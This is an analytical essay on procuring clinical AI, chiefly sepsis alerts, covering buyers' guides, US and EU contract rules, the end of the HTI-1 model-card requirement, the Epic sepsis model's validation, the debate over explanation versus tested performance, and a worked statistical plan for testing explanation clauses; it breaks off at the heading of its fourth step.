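*A Buyer's Guide to AI in Health and Care* (Joshi and Cushnan, 2020) sets out ten questions for health organisations in England. The question on suppliers' performance claims is mostly about tests. The guide advises buyers to ask for details of the validation and to expect at least a test on past data that the model had not seen. It also advises them to check where the supplier set the threshold, because the results change with it, and to compare the model with whatever it will replace. The guide's summary mentions explainability once, in a list of safety credentials with robustness, fairness and privacy.

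Joshi and Cushnan recommend a summary figure called the area under the curve (AUC), which does not depend on the threshold. For a sepsis tool, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The AUC is convenient for comparing bids, but a hospital runs the tool at a particular threshold, and the AUC doesn't show how many false alarms its nurses would get at that threshold.

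In the US, the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) covers an AI tool from first idea to retirement. The council is a coalition of private healthcare organisations, and its cybersecurity group wrote the guide. Under the guide, a hospital must decide what level of explainability the intended use requires before it approaches any supplier. This order is sensible because a hospital that has not decided what it needs will probably accept whatever each supplier offers. The guide separately recommends getting the supplier's testing documents and validating the product before it goes live and again after updates.

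The guide's risk levels are harder to apply to a sepsis alert, which fits the descriptions of two levels. Decision support counts as medium impact if clinicians make the final decision, on the assumption that they review every output and that validation catches errors. Predictive models that influence treatment planning count as high impact. Clinicians in the trials also had the final decision and still accepted much of the wrong advice, so a hospital should hesitate to choose the lower level just because a nurse can overrule the tool.

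The EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement come closest to the invented hospital's draft. Procurement specialists working with the European Commission wrote them and updated them in March 2025. Public bodies may choose to include them in contracts. The version for high-risk systems requires the supplier, on request, to help the buyer explain a particular result to the person it affects. The supplier must identify the main factors behind the result and the changes to the input that would have led to a different one. In practice, these are a feature attribution and a counterfactual, which are weak evidence that an alert is right.

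US federal agencies, including the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs its own hospitals, buy AI under M-25-22, a White House memorandum of April 2025. The memorandum calls for contract terms that let an agency monitor and evaluate a system's performance while it is in use. Later White House guidance on language models calls for suppliers to provide basic documents, such as a model card. This guidance applies alongside M-25-22, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their procurement policies. In June 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates government-wide contracts, proposed a standard clause for language models. The clause is about how suppliers handle government data, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

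| Document | Request for reasons | Request for test results |
|---|---|---|
| Joshi and Cushnan | Explainability, as one of four safety credentials | Tests on unseen data, the threshold, a comparison with current practice, a plan for declining performance |
| Health Sector Coordinating Council | The level of explainability that the hospital decides it needs | Supplier's testing documents, validation before use and after updates |
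| EU model clauses | Main factors behind a result, and what would have changed it | Agreed levels of accuracy |
| M-25-22 | No set form of explanation | Monitoring and evaluation during the contract |

The requests for test results are mostly more exact than the requests for explanations. Reporting performance on unseen data at a stated threshold is a fairly clear task. But a supplier asked to show "explainability" can send a heat map, a leaflet or a paragraph about its values, and the panel has no agreed way to judge which is good enough.

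### What developers write when a policy demands explanations

Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, tested whether a buyer could get better explanations by writing a longer or stricter clause. They ran two experiments with 194 graduate students on a course about building products with machine learning. Most of the students had data science experience from jobs, internships or research. The students had attended lectures and a lab session on explanation methods, but had no special training in explaining models to people outside the field.

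The participants had to explain a hypothetical low-cost device that screens for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Nurses or volunteers would use the device in mobile clinics and patients' homes. Its model grades the disease from 0 (none) to 4 (severe), using the patient's age, gender and eye images. The researchers supplied the data and a trained model. Each participant had about eight working hours to produce web pages explaining both the device as a whole and a single diagnosis.

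In the first experiment, the researchers varied the policy that 124 participants had to follow. Some got one sentence asking for plain-language documentation and "clear, timely, and accessible" explanations. Others also got a detailed list that included evidence of accuracy, the device's limitations and a way to report harm. Some versions of the policy said its purpose was to help people and AI work together, some said it was to preserve people's dignity, and some gave no purpose.

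Neither the length nor the purpose made much difference. Participants tended to report the model's accuracy even when their policy did not require it. They seldom named the organisation responsible for the device, although the first sentence of every version of the policy required it. They seem to have written what they already knew how to write. Almost all of their explanations of single diagnoses (98%) marked parts of the eye image with a standard tool such as LIME, often without explaining what the marks meant. Many participants also said they had complied when they clearly had not.

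In the second experiment, the researchers gave 70 participants the detailed policy and graded them on compliance. They also specified that the handbook was for nurses and volunteers and the handout was for patients. Compliance rose for almost every requirement, though only 20% of participants stated which personal data the device had used and 47% gave a way to report misuse or harm.

The explanations were still poorly suited to their readers. The researchers judged that readers would need expertise in machine learning to understand 88% of the patient explanations in the first experiment and 86% in the second. Only four patient explanations met the required reading level, that of an American 13- or 14-year-old. One participant printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. The clearest improvement was that more handbooks described how the device fits into a patient's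 care, perhaps because the requirements on harm and reporting made participants think about it.

A few participants did much better. One handout told the patient that the scan showed a serious condition, described what was happening in the eye in one sentence, and advised seeing a specialist urgently. The clinicians the researchers spoke to preferred even less information than the best handouts contained.

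The participants were students, so the 88% should not be taken as an estimate for commercial products. A medical device company would have clinicians to consult, and perhaps designers and regulatory specialists. Its staff would also have more than eight hours and more at stake than a grade. The fact that the participants were students is less convincing as an explanation of why the policy had so little effect. Twenty-nine percent had already worked in industry, and the students had studied explanation methods more recently than most working developers. They had the technical skill but failed to see that a patient needs different information from a developer, and longer rules did not teach them this.

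The study has other limits that matter as much. The researchers judged the quality of the explanations themselves, and no nurse or patient read them. The two experiments took place in different semesters, and only the second specified the readers for everyone, so grading may not have caused the whole rise in compliance. However, one result supports the researchers' interpretation. The second policy omitted the requirement to name the responsible organisation, and compliance with that requirement did not rise.

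If suppliers' developers respond at all similarly, the invented hospital would gain little by adding adjectives such as "clear" and "meaningful" to its requirement for "an explanation for each alert". A supplier can satisfy these adjectives with a feature attribution and a paragraph about how to read it. Specifying that the explanation is for nurses would help a little, and requiring the supplier to show that nurses can use it would probably help more.

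### The US model card and its removal

Since January 2025, US hospitals have not had to negotiate for much of the information that buyers' guides recommend requesting. A federal rule known as HTI-1 applied to certified health record systems, which support more than 96% of US hospitals, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). If such a system offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, the system's developer had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. These included who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, how it was validated and how well it performed. The software had to present them in plain language, on the screen or through a link, according to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a professional society for health technology.

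These attributes described the whole tool and did not explain any single alert. The rule also left a gap by letting the software indicate that information for certain attributes was not available, according to Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data Technology and Interoperability*. Still, a panel that found "not available" listed for the results of outside testing would have learned something that a sales presentation would probably leave out.

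The duty ends on 28 December 2026. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, removed it in a rule known as HTI-5. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) presents the whole rule as a way to reduce burdens on developers and support innovation. The proposed rule would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 criteria, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), whereas the final rule removed 14. But ONC kept its plan to end both the model card and developers' duty to apply risk management to their predictive tools.

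*Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), from the health AI blog Nonalgorithmic, summarises ONC's three main reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. When ONC proposed the change, it also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*.

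The first reason is probably true but proves little. A model card is the same for every patient, so a nurse who has read that a tool is untested in intensive care gains nothing by opening the card again at the next alert. A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, and some commenters argued that the real readers were hospitals' governance, procurement and safety teams. Such a team might open a card only once, before deciding whether to use the tool on thousands of patients. Counting how often clinicians open the card during care would miss almost all of that use. In a letter to ONC, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to a nutrition label. The comparison fits in one respect, because people read nutrition labels more when buying food than when eating it.

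The cards' defenders argue that procurement teams are the natural readers, but that doesn't show that these teams read the cards carefully or bought better tools because of them. ONC was entitled to ask for evidence of benefit, although the duty was less than two years old and there had been little time to gather any.

The second reason is hard to judge from the published savings. The health department expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, and Pennic (2026) reports the same figure in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. But this figure covers the whole rule, so it does not show what the model cards cost. The EHR Association (2026), which represents suppliers of health record software, was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations, but its brief statement does not mention the cards.

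The third reason is only partly right. The FDA regards sepsis alerts as medical devices, but it does not review exempt software before sale. Nonalgorithmic concludes that for tools outside FDA review, only the rule against discrimination remains. That slightly overstates the gap, because a supplier that wants the exemption still has a reason to describe its data and validation to clinicians, although nobody has to check that description before the supplier starts selling.

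Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and to ask for them again with every update. Hospitals with enough bargaining power would then regain most of what the rule provided. A small rural hospital may have to take the supplier's standard contract, whereas the old rule gave it the same information a large teaching hospital received, without negotiation.

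### What the supplier gets to choose

Even a detailed clause leaves the supplier many choices, including the explanation method and its settings, as Bordt, Finck and colleagues showed. The supplier can also choose the examples. Someone determined to mislead can build explanations that hide what a model relies on.

Any salesperson would pick good examples, and doing so isn't dishonest. Suppose a tool's reasons look medically sensible for only 10% of its alerts. From 1,000 past alerts, the supplier still has 100 with sensible reasons, and a presentation needs only five. The supplier of a much better tool would give a similar presentation. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the panel should hardly change its mind about the tool.

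The panel would learn more from the samples if it picked five past alerts at random. A tool whose reasons look sensible 90% of the time would give sensible-looking reasons for all five about 59% of the time, compared with about 8% for a tool whose reasons look sensible 60% of the time. Five sensible-looking reasons would therefore favour the first tool by about 7.6 to 1, but the panel would still not know which tool is right more often.

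Suppliers can also choose how they report test results, including which hospitals to use, how to define sepsis, where to set the threshold and whether to count patients or individual predictions. In the Boston study, the last choice alone changed the number of false alerts per true alert by a factor of four. But a buyer can specify these choices in the contract, so that the supplier's figure can be tested. If a supplier promises to catch 60% of sepsis cases at a threshold of 25, the hospital can later count the cases and hold the supplier to its promise. It is much harder to show that a supplier has broken a promise to provide meaningful explanations.

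The way a buyer pays can also give a supplier a reason to prefer certain errors. WISeR is a pilot programme in Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people. It uses AI to help decide in advance whether to pay for certain treatments, and the suppliers get part of the money that refusals save. In Texas, according to Nonalgorithmic, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians must therefore have approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not.

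That figure is not necessarily an error rate, because the software may have been set up to pass doubtful requests to people. But Medicare should know it when a supplier has a financial interest in refusals. The figure came from recording what the AI recommended and what the reviewers then did, and a written reason for each decision could not have supplied it. The public learned of problems in the pilot only after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued to obtain the pilot's records.

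### The Epic sepsis model on paper and in use

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model is the best-known case of a supplier's figures disagreeing with an outside measurement. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it before there was much independent evidence about its accuracy. Epic's own documents gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, which would make it a fairly good tool.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. At the threshold the hospital used, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

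Part of the gap came from which scores each side counted. When the Michigan researchers also included scores from the first three hours after sepsis began, the AUC rose to 0.80, close to Epic's figures. By then, staff may already have started treatment, and the model's scores could reflect it. So Epic's figures may have been accurate by its own way of counting but misleading for a hospital that wanted early warning. A panel could have discovered this only if the supplier's documents stated when sepsis was taken to begin and which scores counted, and only if someone on the panel understood why that mattered.

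Explanations of single alerts would not have exposed the problem, because a high lactate or a fast pulse is a sensible reason for an alert whether the alert comes six hours before the doctors act or one hour after.

These results are for an earlier version of the model. The news outlet STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model, changed how it defined the start of sepsis and begun to recommend that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. The published results for version 2 are better, though the hospitals and methods differ.

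| | First version, Michigan (2021) | Version 2, Boston area (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 6 | 25 |
| Sepsis cases flagged | 33% | 62% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 12% | about 15% |

The newer version seems to catch nearly twice the share of cases without a higher proportion of false alarms. A panel that rejected it because of the 2021 study would be judging software that Epic has replaced. Accepting it because of the Boston results would also be risky, since version 2's results vary a lot between health systems and Epic could not show in a bid how the hospital's own wards would compare.

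## Whether tested performance can replace explanation

Researchers exposed the weakness of Epic's first sepsis model by comparing its scores with what happened to patients, and they did not have to explain a single alert. Some philosophers, doctors and lawyers think that buyers should judge medical AI in general this way. Their case has four premises:

1. Medicine already accepts treatments that nobody can fully explain, if trials show that they work.
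2. Current explanation methods do not reliably show whether an AI is right about a single patient.
3. Post-hoc explanations make people feel that they understand a model when they don't.
4. Trials and monitoring directly measure how well a tool works for patients.

If all four are true, hospitals and regulators should stop requiring explanations and demand trials and monitoring instead.

### Treatments that nobody can explain

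Doctors have long used aspirin, paracetamol and lithium without knowing exactly how they work, as Da Silva (2023) points out in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*. The philosopher Alex John London applied this point to AI in 2019. According to Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), London argues that medicine and machine learning both produce tools that work before anyone knows why. He thinks causal explanations of such tools are often misleading, so people should judge a model as they would a drug, preferably by a randomised trial.

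Medical history gives some support to the view that tested performance can replace explanation. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the plausible theory that the cancer would then be less likely to return. Trials eventually showed the theory was false.

But a drug is a fixed substance, while a model's accuracy depends on the equipment, records and patients around it. Doctors often assume that a drug's benefits carry over from a trial to ordinary care, but Grote argues that nobody can assume this of a model, which may do much worse at another hospital in the same city. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed expert eye doctors during its development, but at a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting left it unable to grade many images. A supplier can also change a model after the trial.

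This is a good reason to distrust an old trial from somewhere else, but a weaker reason to ask for explanations. A heat map would not have revealed the problem with the Thai hospital's lighting, but a short local test probably would have. Grote accepts that a model can work well in new places without being transparent, and that transparency doesn't guarantee it will. Explanations are more useful for finding faults that local tests miss, such as a shortcut that also works at the new hospital.

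A different weakness of monitoring is that outcomes accumulate slowly. Suppose the invented hospital treats 330 patients with sepsis a year, and an update lowers the share that the tool flags from 62% to 50%. In a typical month the tool would flag about 14 patients instead of 17, but an unchanged tool would flag 14 or fewer about one month in six. After six months the gap would be too large to attribute to chance, but by then the tool would have missed about 20 extra patients. A technical team that tracked the feature weights behind the scores might notice a change sooner, without waiting for outcomes. A weekly count of alerts might reveal the change just as quickly.

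### Average accuracy and the single patient

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that current explainability methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. As Da Silva summarises their view, a heat map shows what was relevant to an output, but not why it was relevant or whether it should have been.

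Trial results have a similar gap. Suppose a trial finds that an AI is right about 90% of patients and doctors are right about 80%. A doctor who knows only these two figures has no reason to overrule the AI for one patient rather than another. The best she can do is agree every time and be wrong about one patient in ten. Grote objects that London's approach leaves clinicians little to do except defer to the AI, which makes it harder for them to share decisions with patients.

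Testing can partly close this gap. Researchers can report a tool's accuracy separately for different groups of patients, so that a doctor knows when to be more careful. But the groups soon become too small for precise estimates. If a trial includes 40 sepsis patients who have just had bowel surgery and the tool flags 25 of them, its true sensitivity for such patients could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 76%.

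The gap supports the use of explanations only if they can fill it. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that they sometimes do. It cites Senoner and colleagues (2024), who found that radiologists working with an AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when they also saw heat maps. With the heat maps, they were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

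This is direct evidence that explanations can help with single patients. It doesn't justify a general requirement, because explanations brought no such benefit in most of the trials with clinicians. It also comes from a trial that tested the clinician, the AI and the explanation together, so even the best case for explanations relies on tested performance.

### A false sense of understanding

Many post-hoc methods, like LIME, explain a model by fitting a simpler one to its outputs. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, object that the reasons these methods give are not necessarily the real reasons for the model's outputs. They say such explanations give users "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works. *To explain or not to explain?* warns that clinicians may also mistake a correlation in the explanation for a cause.

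Hatherley and colleagues reply that an approximation can still improve understanding. Scientists learn a great deal from idealised models that are literally false. Human experts also give reasons that don't match the mental process behind their judgements, and people rely on those reasons anyway. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change when its inputs changed. Being able to predict this is a limited kind of understanding, and researchers can measure it.

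The comparison with human experts is less convincing. A hospital can question a surgeon, ask a colleague and look at years of results, but it usually has no such history for a new tool's explanations. It cannot rely on users' impressions either. Hatherley and colleagues also mention a study in which explanations with no content produced about as much self-reported trust as genuine ones.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Babic and colleagues suggest letting users see how a model's output changes when they alter the inputs. Their example is a computer aid that a doctor and expectant parents might use together to decide whether to resuscitate an extremely premature baby. Such a tool provides something very similar to a counterfactual explanation, and its answers come from the model itself rather than an approximation of it. A hospital could accept everything Babic and colleagues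 say about approximations and still ask for a button that recalculates a sepsis score as if the patient's lactate were normal.

### Whether buyers would get the trials

Babic and colleagues want regulators to ask how a tool performs when its intended users use it, and to give more weight to well-designed trials, at least for some higher-risk devices. They compare medical AI to a prescription drug. A doctor may know nothing about how the drug's trial worked, but can trust the drug because the FDA approved it and other experts examined it.

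That trust makes sense only if someone has done the trial. Babic and colleagues reported in 2021 that most medical AI devices had reached the US market by showing substantial equivalence to an existing device, usually without a clinical trial. A hospital that dropped its explanation clause because of this argument could therefore have neither an explanation nor a trial.

Relying on tested performance instead of explanation would also require deciding what result is good enough. Grote criticises a related theory for defining a reliable model as one that is more likely to be right than an unreliable one. By that standard, a model only slightly better than a very poor one would count as reliable.

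The argument also depends on explanations having drawbacks, since otherwise a hospital could ask for both explanations and tested performance. Babic and colleagues say that a rule requiring reasonably faithful explanations could keep accurate but complicated models off the market, especially for images and genetic data. This is plausible for a strict rule, but the invented hospital's clause would exclude almost no models, because a supplier can attach SHAP values or a heat map to almost anything. The main drawbacks of such a loose clause are that it takes up nurses' time and gives false assurance.

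### Models that need no separate explanation

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) argues that people should use interpretable models for such decisions instead of black boxes, whether explained or well tested. She calls it a myth that there is "necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability". She also argues that a completely faithful explanation would be identical to the model, so nobody would need the original. This shows that a useful explanation must leave something out, though not that it must include something false.

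Good examples support Rudin's view. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) describes a stroke prediction model that matched the most accurate algorithms and was as easy to interpret as the scores doctors already use. Da Silva objects that a readable model is not guaranteed to be among the best for a given task. Both can be right, because Rudin denies only that a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is necessary.

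Grote defends a more moderate version of Rudin's view. A simple model such as a decision tree is unlikely to read images as well as the best neural networks. Developers can instead build readable parts into a neural network. Grote's main example is a mammography model that compares the edge of a lesion with typical edges it learned from radiologists' markings. The radiologists had an AUC of 0.91 and the model scored about seven points lower. It is unclear how an unrestricted network would have done on the same task, so the study doesn't show how much the readable parts reduce the model's accuracy.

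Grote gives another reason not to choose the model with the highest score. Some models do well on a benchmark because they have adapted to its peculiarities, and a more restricted model may perform more consistently across hospitals. Grote admits that this is an empirical claim, which could turn out to be false as models improve. In that case, buyers would have to choose between a model that performs superbly in some conditions but fails badly in others and a less impressive but more predictable one. Grote prefers the predictable model for medicine.

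Rudin's argument is strongest for data such as vital signs and blood results, where even Babic and colleagues accept that complicated models may have little advantage. The invented hospital could therefore ask the supplier to run both its model and a short scoring rule on the same patients and report both results. If the opaque model catches only a few more cases, the hospital may reasonably prefer the rule. But it shouldn't assume that the rule will help nurses catch more errors. Grote and Da Silva both cite an experiment in which people had trouble noticing mistakes even in simple, readable models, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

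### Reasons owed to the people affected

Some arguments for explanation do not treat it as evidence of accuracy. Da Silva discusses one by the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, who thinks the law should oblige organisations to be able to explain and justify algorithmic decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities. Maclure's argument requires decisions to be justifiable as well as correct because it appeals to public reason, the idea that those with power over others must give them reasons they could reasonably accept.

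Da Silva replies that people are owed reasons for using a tool, which are different from an account of how it works. Safety reviews, funding decisions and professional guidelines can supply those reasons, as they do for drugs. A doctor who prescribes lithium must tell the patient about the risks and alternatives but need not explain how lithium works in the brain. Da Silva says doctors should also tell patients when a tool is opaque and when an audit has found something odd.

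This is convincing for a sepsis alert, after which a clinician examines the patient and decides what to do, but less so when software decides who gets something scarce. Despite their doubts about explanations, Babic and colleagues make an exception for a system that decides which patients get a limited number of dialysis machines. They would use an interpretable model with rules fixed in advance, and would give up some accuracy for a fair procedure.

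Da Silva thinks that opaque tools can meet a common standard for fair rationing, which requires public decisions on relevant grounds and a chance to appeal. But if nobody knows what counted against a patient who loses a place on dialysis, she could use an appeal to correct an error in her records but not to argue that the rule itself was unfair. Blackman, who reviewed the arguments on both sides, finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the case against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

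### Contesting a diagnosis

Patients may also want an explanation so that they can challenge a diagnosis. *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (Ploug and Holm, 2025) lists questions a patient might reasonably ask when a doctor has used AI, including what alternatives the doctor considered, why the doctor followed the AI's advice, how good the AI is, and whether its developer has a conflict of interest. A feature attribution answers none of these questions. A patient who expected a different diagnosis wants to know why the doctor ruled it out, but AI systems often give no reasons for rejecting alternatives.

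Ploug and Holm say that the most widely used methods explain a system in general and not a particular case. This is an overstatement, because they include LIME, which does explain single outputs. Their main point still holds, since weights for one patient would not explain why she has one disease and not another.

They conclude that an explanation of this kind will rarely affect a patient's grounds for contesting a diagnosis. Those grounds usually concern the patient's own case, and the best remedy may be a second opinion. In one of their examples, a patient learns that the model gives weight to a certain test, which she knows she has never had. To challenge the result, she needs only an accurate list of the information the model used.

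### Responsibility after harm

After a patient is harmed, an investigator has to find out what went wrong and who should be held responsible. Babic and colleagues doubt that post-hoc explanations help, because these explanations only approximate the calculation behind the output. A modern system may also have several opaque components, so the investigator would have to piece together several partial explanations.

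Da Silva argues that courts can assign responsibility without knowing how a model works. If a hospital used a tool on children when the supplier had validated it only on adults, the hospital should be liable whether or not anyone can explain the error. This argument covers cases in which someone ignored a known limit, but it doesn't help much when everyone followed the instructions and the tool still failed. The investigator then needs to know whether the cause was a wrong blood result, a design fault or a reasonable prediction that turned out to be wrong. Rerunning the same version of the model with corrected inputs would probably reveal more than the explanation it produced at the time.

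### Whether unfaithful reasons can serve these purposes

Hatherley and colleagues describe a manager who rejects an upgrade and blames the budget, but is really worried about how the upgrade would affect their own role. Lack of money may still be a good reason to reject it. But nobody can rely on that stated reason, because the manager would reject the upgrade even if the money were available.

A patient could be in the same position. Suppose software moves a man down the waiting list for a knee operation and gives his weight as the reason, when the score really depended on missed appointments. His weight might be an acceptable medical reason to wait, but he could lose 15 kilograms and stay where he was on the list. He would also have no reason to mention that he missed the appointments because the hospital had his old address. An unfaithful explanation is worse than none for contesting a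 decision because it leads the patient to dispute the wrong thing.

It also fails as public justification if the software in effect makes the decision, because the hospital is then giving reasons it did not act on. Each refusal may look acceptable on its own yet be part of a pattern that the hospital could not defend in public.

The situation is different when a clinician makes the decision herself. A doctor might read an unfaithful explanation of an AI's score, check the chart and prescribe antibiotics because of the patient's fever and lactate. She can honestly give those as her reasons, whatever produced the score. If she would have prescribed the antibiotics regardless of the chart because the AI recommended them, she is in the manager's position.

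Unfaithful reasons can mislead an investigator about the cause of an error, but they can still affect who is responsible. If a nurse dismissed an alert because of a false reason on the screen, the supplier may deserve part of the blame.

### Disagreements about facts and about what patients are owed

Researchers could settle much of this debate by testing each claim separately, as the editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* recommends.

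| Question | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| Does a model's accuracy carry over to another hospital? | Tests on that hospital's patients |
| Is a readable model less accurate? | Results for both models on the same patients |
| Do explanations help clinicians overrule wrong advice? | Trials with and without explanations, using the same advice |
| How much accuracy is a fair procedure worth? | A judgement about values, once the loss of accuracy is known |
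| Is a patient owed the reasons for a correct decision? | A judgement about values |

Trials cannot resolve every disagreement about whether to use an opaque tool. Suppose they had answered all the factual questions about a tool for allocating dialysis, and everyone agreed that it would save three more lives a year than the best readable rule. Babic and colleagues could still prefer the readable rule because it treats patients more fairly, and Da Silva could still defend the opaque tool.

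The invented hospital's sepsis alert raises mostly factual questions, because it prompts staff to examine a patient and doesn't deny anyone care. If the hospital used the same score to decide who gets the last intensive care bed, a patient it turned away could fairly ask why, even if the score was right.

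## How to test an explanation requirement

The invented hospital's draft contract requires "an explanation for each alert", which any list of weights would satisfy. The hospital needs requirements the tool could fail, and it can get them in five steps. It should choose the pass marks before anyone sees a result, since almost any result can look acceptable afterwards. The pass marks below are illustrative.

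| Step | Claim that the sepsis tool could fail |
|---|---|
| 1. Name the reader, the decision and the claim | The reasons help a ward nurse judge whether a flagged patient has sepsis, and so whether to call a doctor at once |
| 2. Test faithfulness | In at least 80% of past alerts, setting the top-listed reading to normal lowers the score more than doing the same to another abnormal reading |
| 3. Plant errors | With the reasons, nurses dismiss more wrong alerts and hardly any more right ones |
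| 4. Validate locally | At a threshold of 25, the tool flags at least 55% of sepsis patients in every large patient group |
| 5. Monitor | These results still hold after six months and after every update |

### Step one: the reader, the decision and the claim

A nurse at 3 a.m. may use an explanation to judge whether a patient has sepsis and decide whether to call a doctor. In the weekly review, the clinical safety officer uses explanations to judge whether the model relies on sound features, and may change the threshold on a ward as a result. A hospital that wants explanations for both purposes should write two requirements, because an attribution can meet one and fail the other.

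If nobody can name a decision that the explanation might change, the hospital should drop the clause and save the money.

### Step two: change the reasons and rerun the score

The woman on the surgical ward scored 41, and the screen attributed 18 of those points to her lactate of 3.1. To test this, someone changes the lactate to 1.0, leaves the rest of her chart alone and runs the tool again. If the score only drops to 40, the explanation was misleading. If it drops a lot, the explanation has passed a fair test. The drop need not be exactly 18 points, because SHAP averages over many combinations of readings.

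A test on one patient proves little, so the hospital should repeat it on several hundred past alerts and compare the effect of normalising the top-listed reading with that of normalising another abnormal reading. If the first lowers the score by 14 points on average and the second by 4, the list is picking out readings that strongly affect the model's score. If the figures were 13 and 12, the ranking would be nearly useless.

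Another useful check is to delete the lactate result, as if nobody had ordered the test. If changing the lactate to normal barely moves the score but deleting the result lowers it, the model is responding mainly to the fact that someone ordered the test.

A failed test can be ambiguous because another reading may carry the same information as the lactate, or because the edited chart may describe an implausible patient, with normal lactate and collapsing blood pressure. Changing related readings together helps with both problems. The hospital also needs the supplier's permission to run edited charts through the exact version it is buying, which is much easier to get before signing the contract. Once the hospital has permission, the test takes little work because a computer can run it overnight.

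### Step three: the planted-error test

The test uses past alerts, so nobody plants an error in live care. Doctors first establish from later records which patients had sepsis. Nurses then read each chart as it stood when the alert fired and decide whether they would call a doctor at once. In one arm they see only the alert and the score with the chart, and in the other they also see the reasons.

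The test should use errors the tool has actually made. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes TORTUS, a tool that writes notes from consultations. Its makers added a safeguard against users who try to manipulate it. The safeguard worked well in offline tests but had no significant effect in real use, because users weren't trying to manipulate the tool. Contrived sepsis errors could likewise give a hospital test results that don't hold in real use.

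Suppose the nurses in each arm read 60 wrong alerts. They dismiss 24 of them (40%) without reasons and 33 (55%) with reasons, a gain of 15 percentage points. The margin of error for a 95% interval is:

1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 60 + 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 60) ≈ 0.18

The true effect could therefore plausibly be anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 33, so the result doesn't show whether there is a gain or a loss. With 240 wrong alerts per arm and the same percentages, the margin of error halves and the interval runs from a gain of 6 points to a gain of 24. If the true gain is 15 points, the larger test has about a 91% chance of distinguishing it from zero, compared with about 38% for the smaller test.

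These figures assume that every decision is independent, which is too optimistic. A sceptical nurse will dismiss most of the alerts she reads and a cautious one very few, so 20 decisions by one nurse contain less information than 20 decisions by 20 nurses. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the margin by √(1 + (m − 1) × ρ), where m is the number of alerts each nurse reads and ρ measures how alike one nurse's decisions are. The last column of the table assumes 12 nurses per arm and a ρ of 0.1.

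| Wrong alerts read per arm | Dismissed without reasons | Dismissed with reasons | 95% interval for the gain | Interval allowing for clustering by nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 24 | 33 | −3 to 33 points | −6 to 36 points |
| 240 | 96 | 132 | 6 to 24 points | 0 to 30 points |

Recruiting more nurses helps more than giving each nurse a longer session. With 40 nurses per arm reading six wrong alerts each, the interval would be about 4 to 26. Alternatively, each nurse can read half her alerts with reasons and half without, in random order, so that differences between nurses largely cancel out. The hospital should also use many different alerts, since some false alarms are easier to spot than others.

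The test must also measure how often nurses dismiss right alerts. Suppose the reasons also raise that share from 10% to 16%. At the Boston rates, for every 10,000 admissions, nurses would make about 180 fewer unnecessary calls but would fail to call a doctor for about 12 more patients with sepsis. Many hospitals would refuse that exchange. If dismissals of right alerts also rose by 15 points, the reasons would have made nurses more sceptical of every alert without helping them tell right alerts from wrong ones.

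Only about one in seven alerts on the ward is correct, so the test should include a higher proportion of correct alerts. Even with 120 correct alerts per arm, the increase from 10% to 16% would remain uncertain, with an interval of about −2 to 14 percentage points before allowing for clustering.

Nobody should expect nurses to dismiss every wrong alert, because some of those patients looked exactly like patients with sepsis and calling a doctor was the right decision. The difference between the arms therefore matters more than either percentage. Nurses in a third arm could see shuffled reasons, as clinicians did in part of the insulin study by He and colleagues. If they do as well as the nurses who see the real reasons, the content of the reasons isn't what helped.

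### Step four: local validation by patient group

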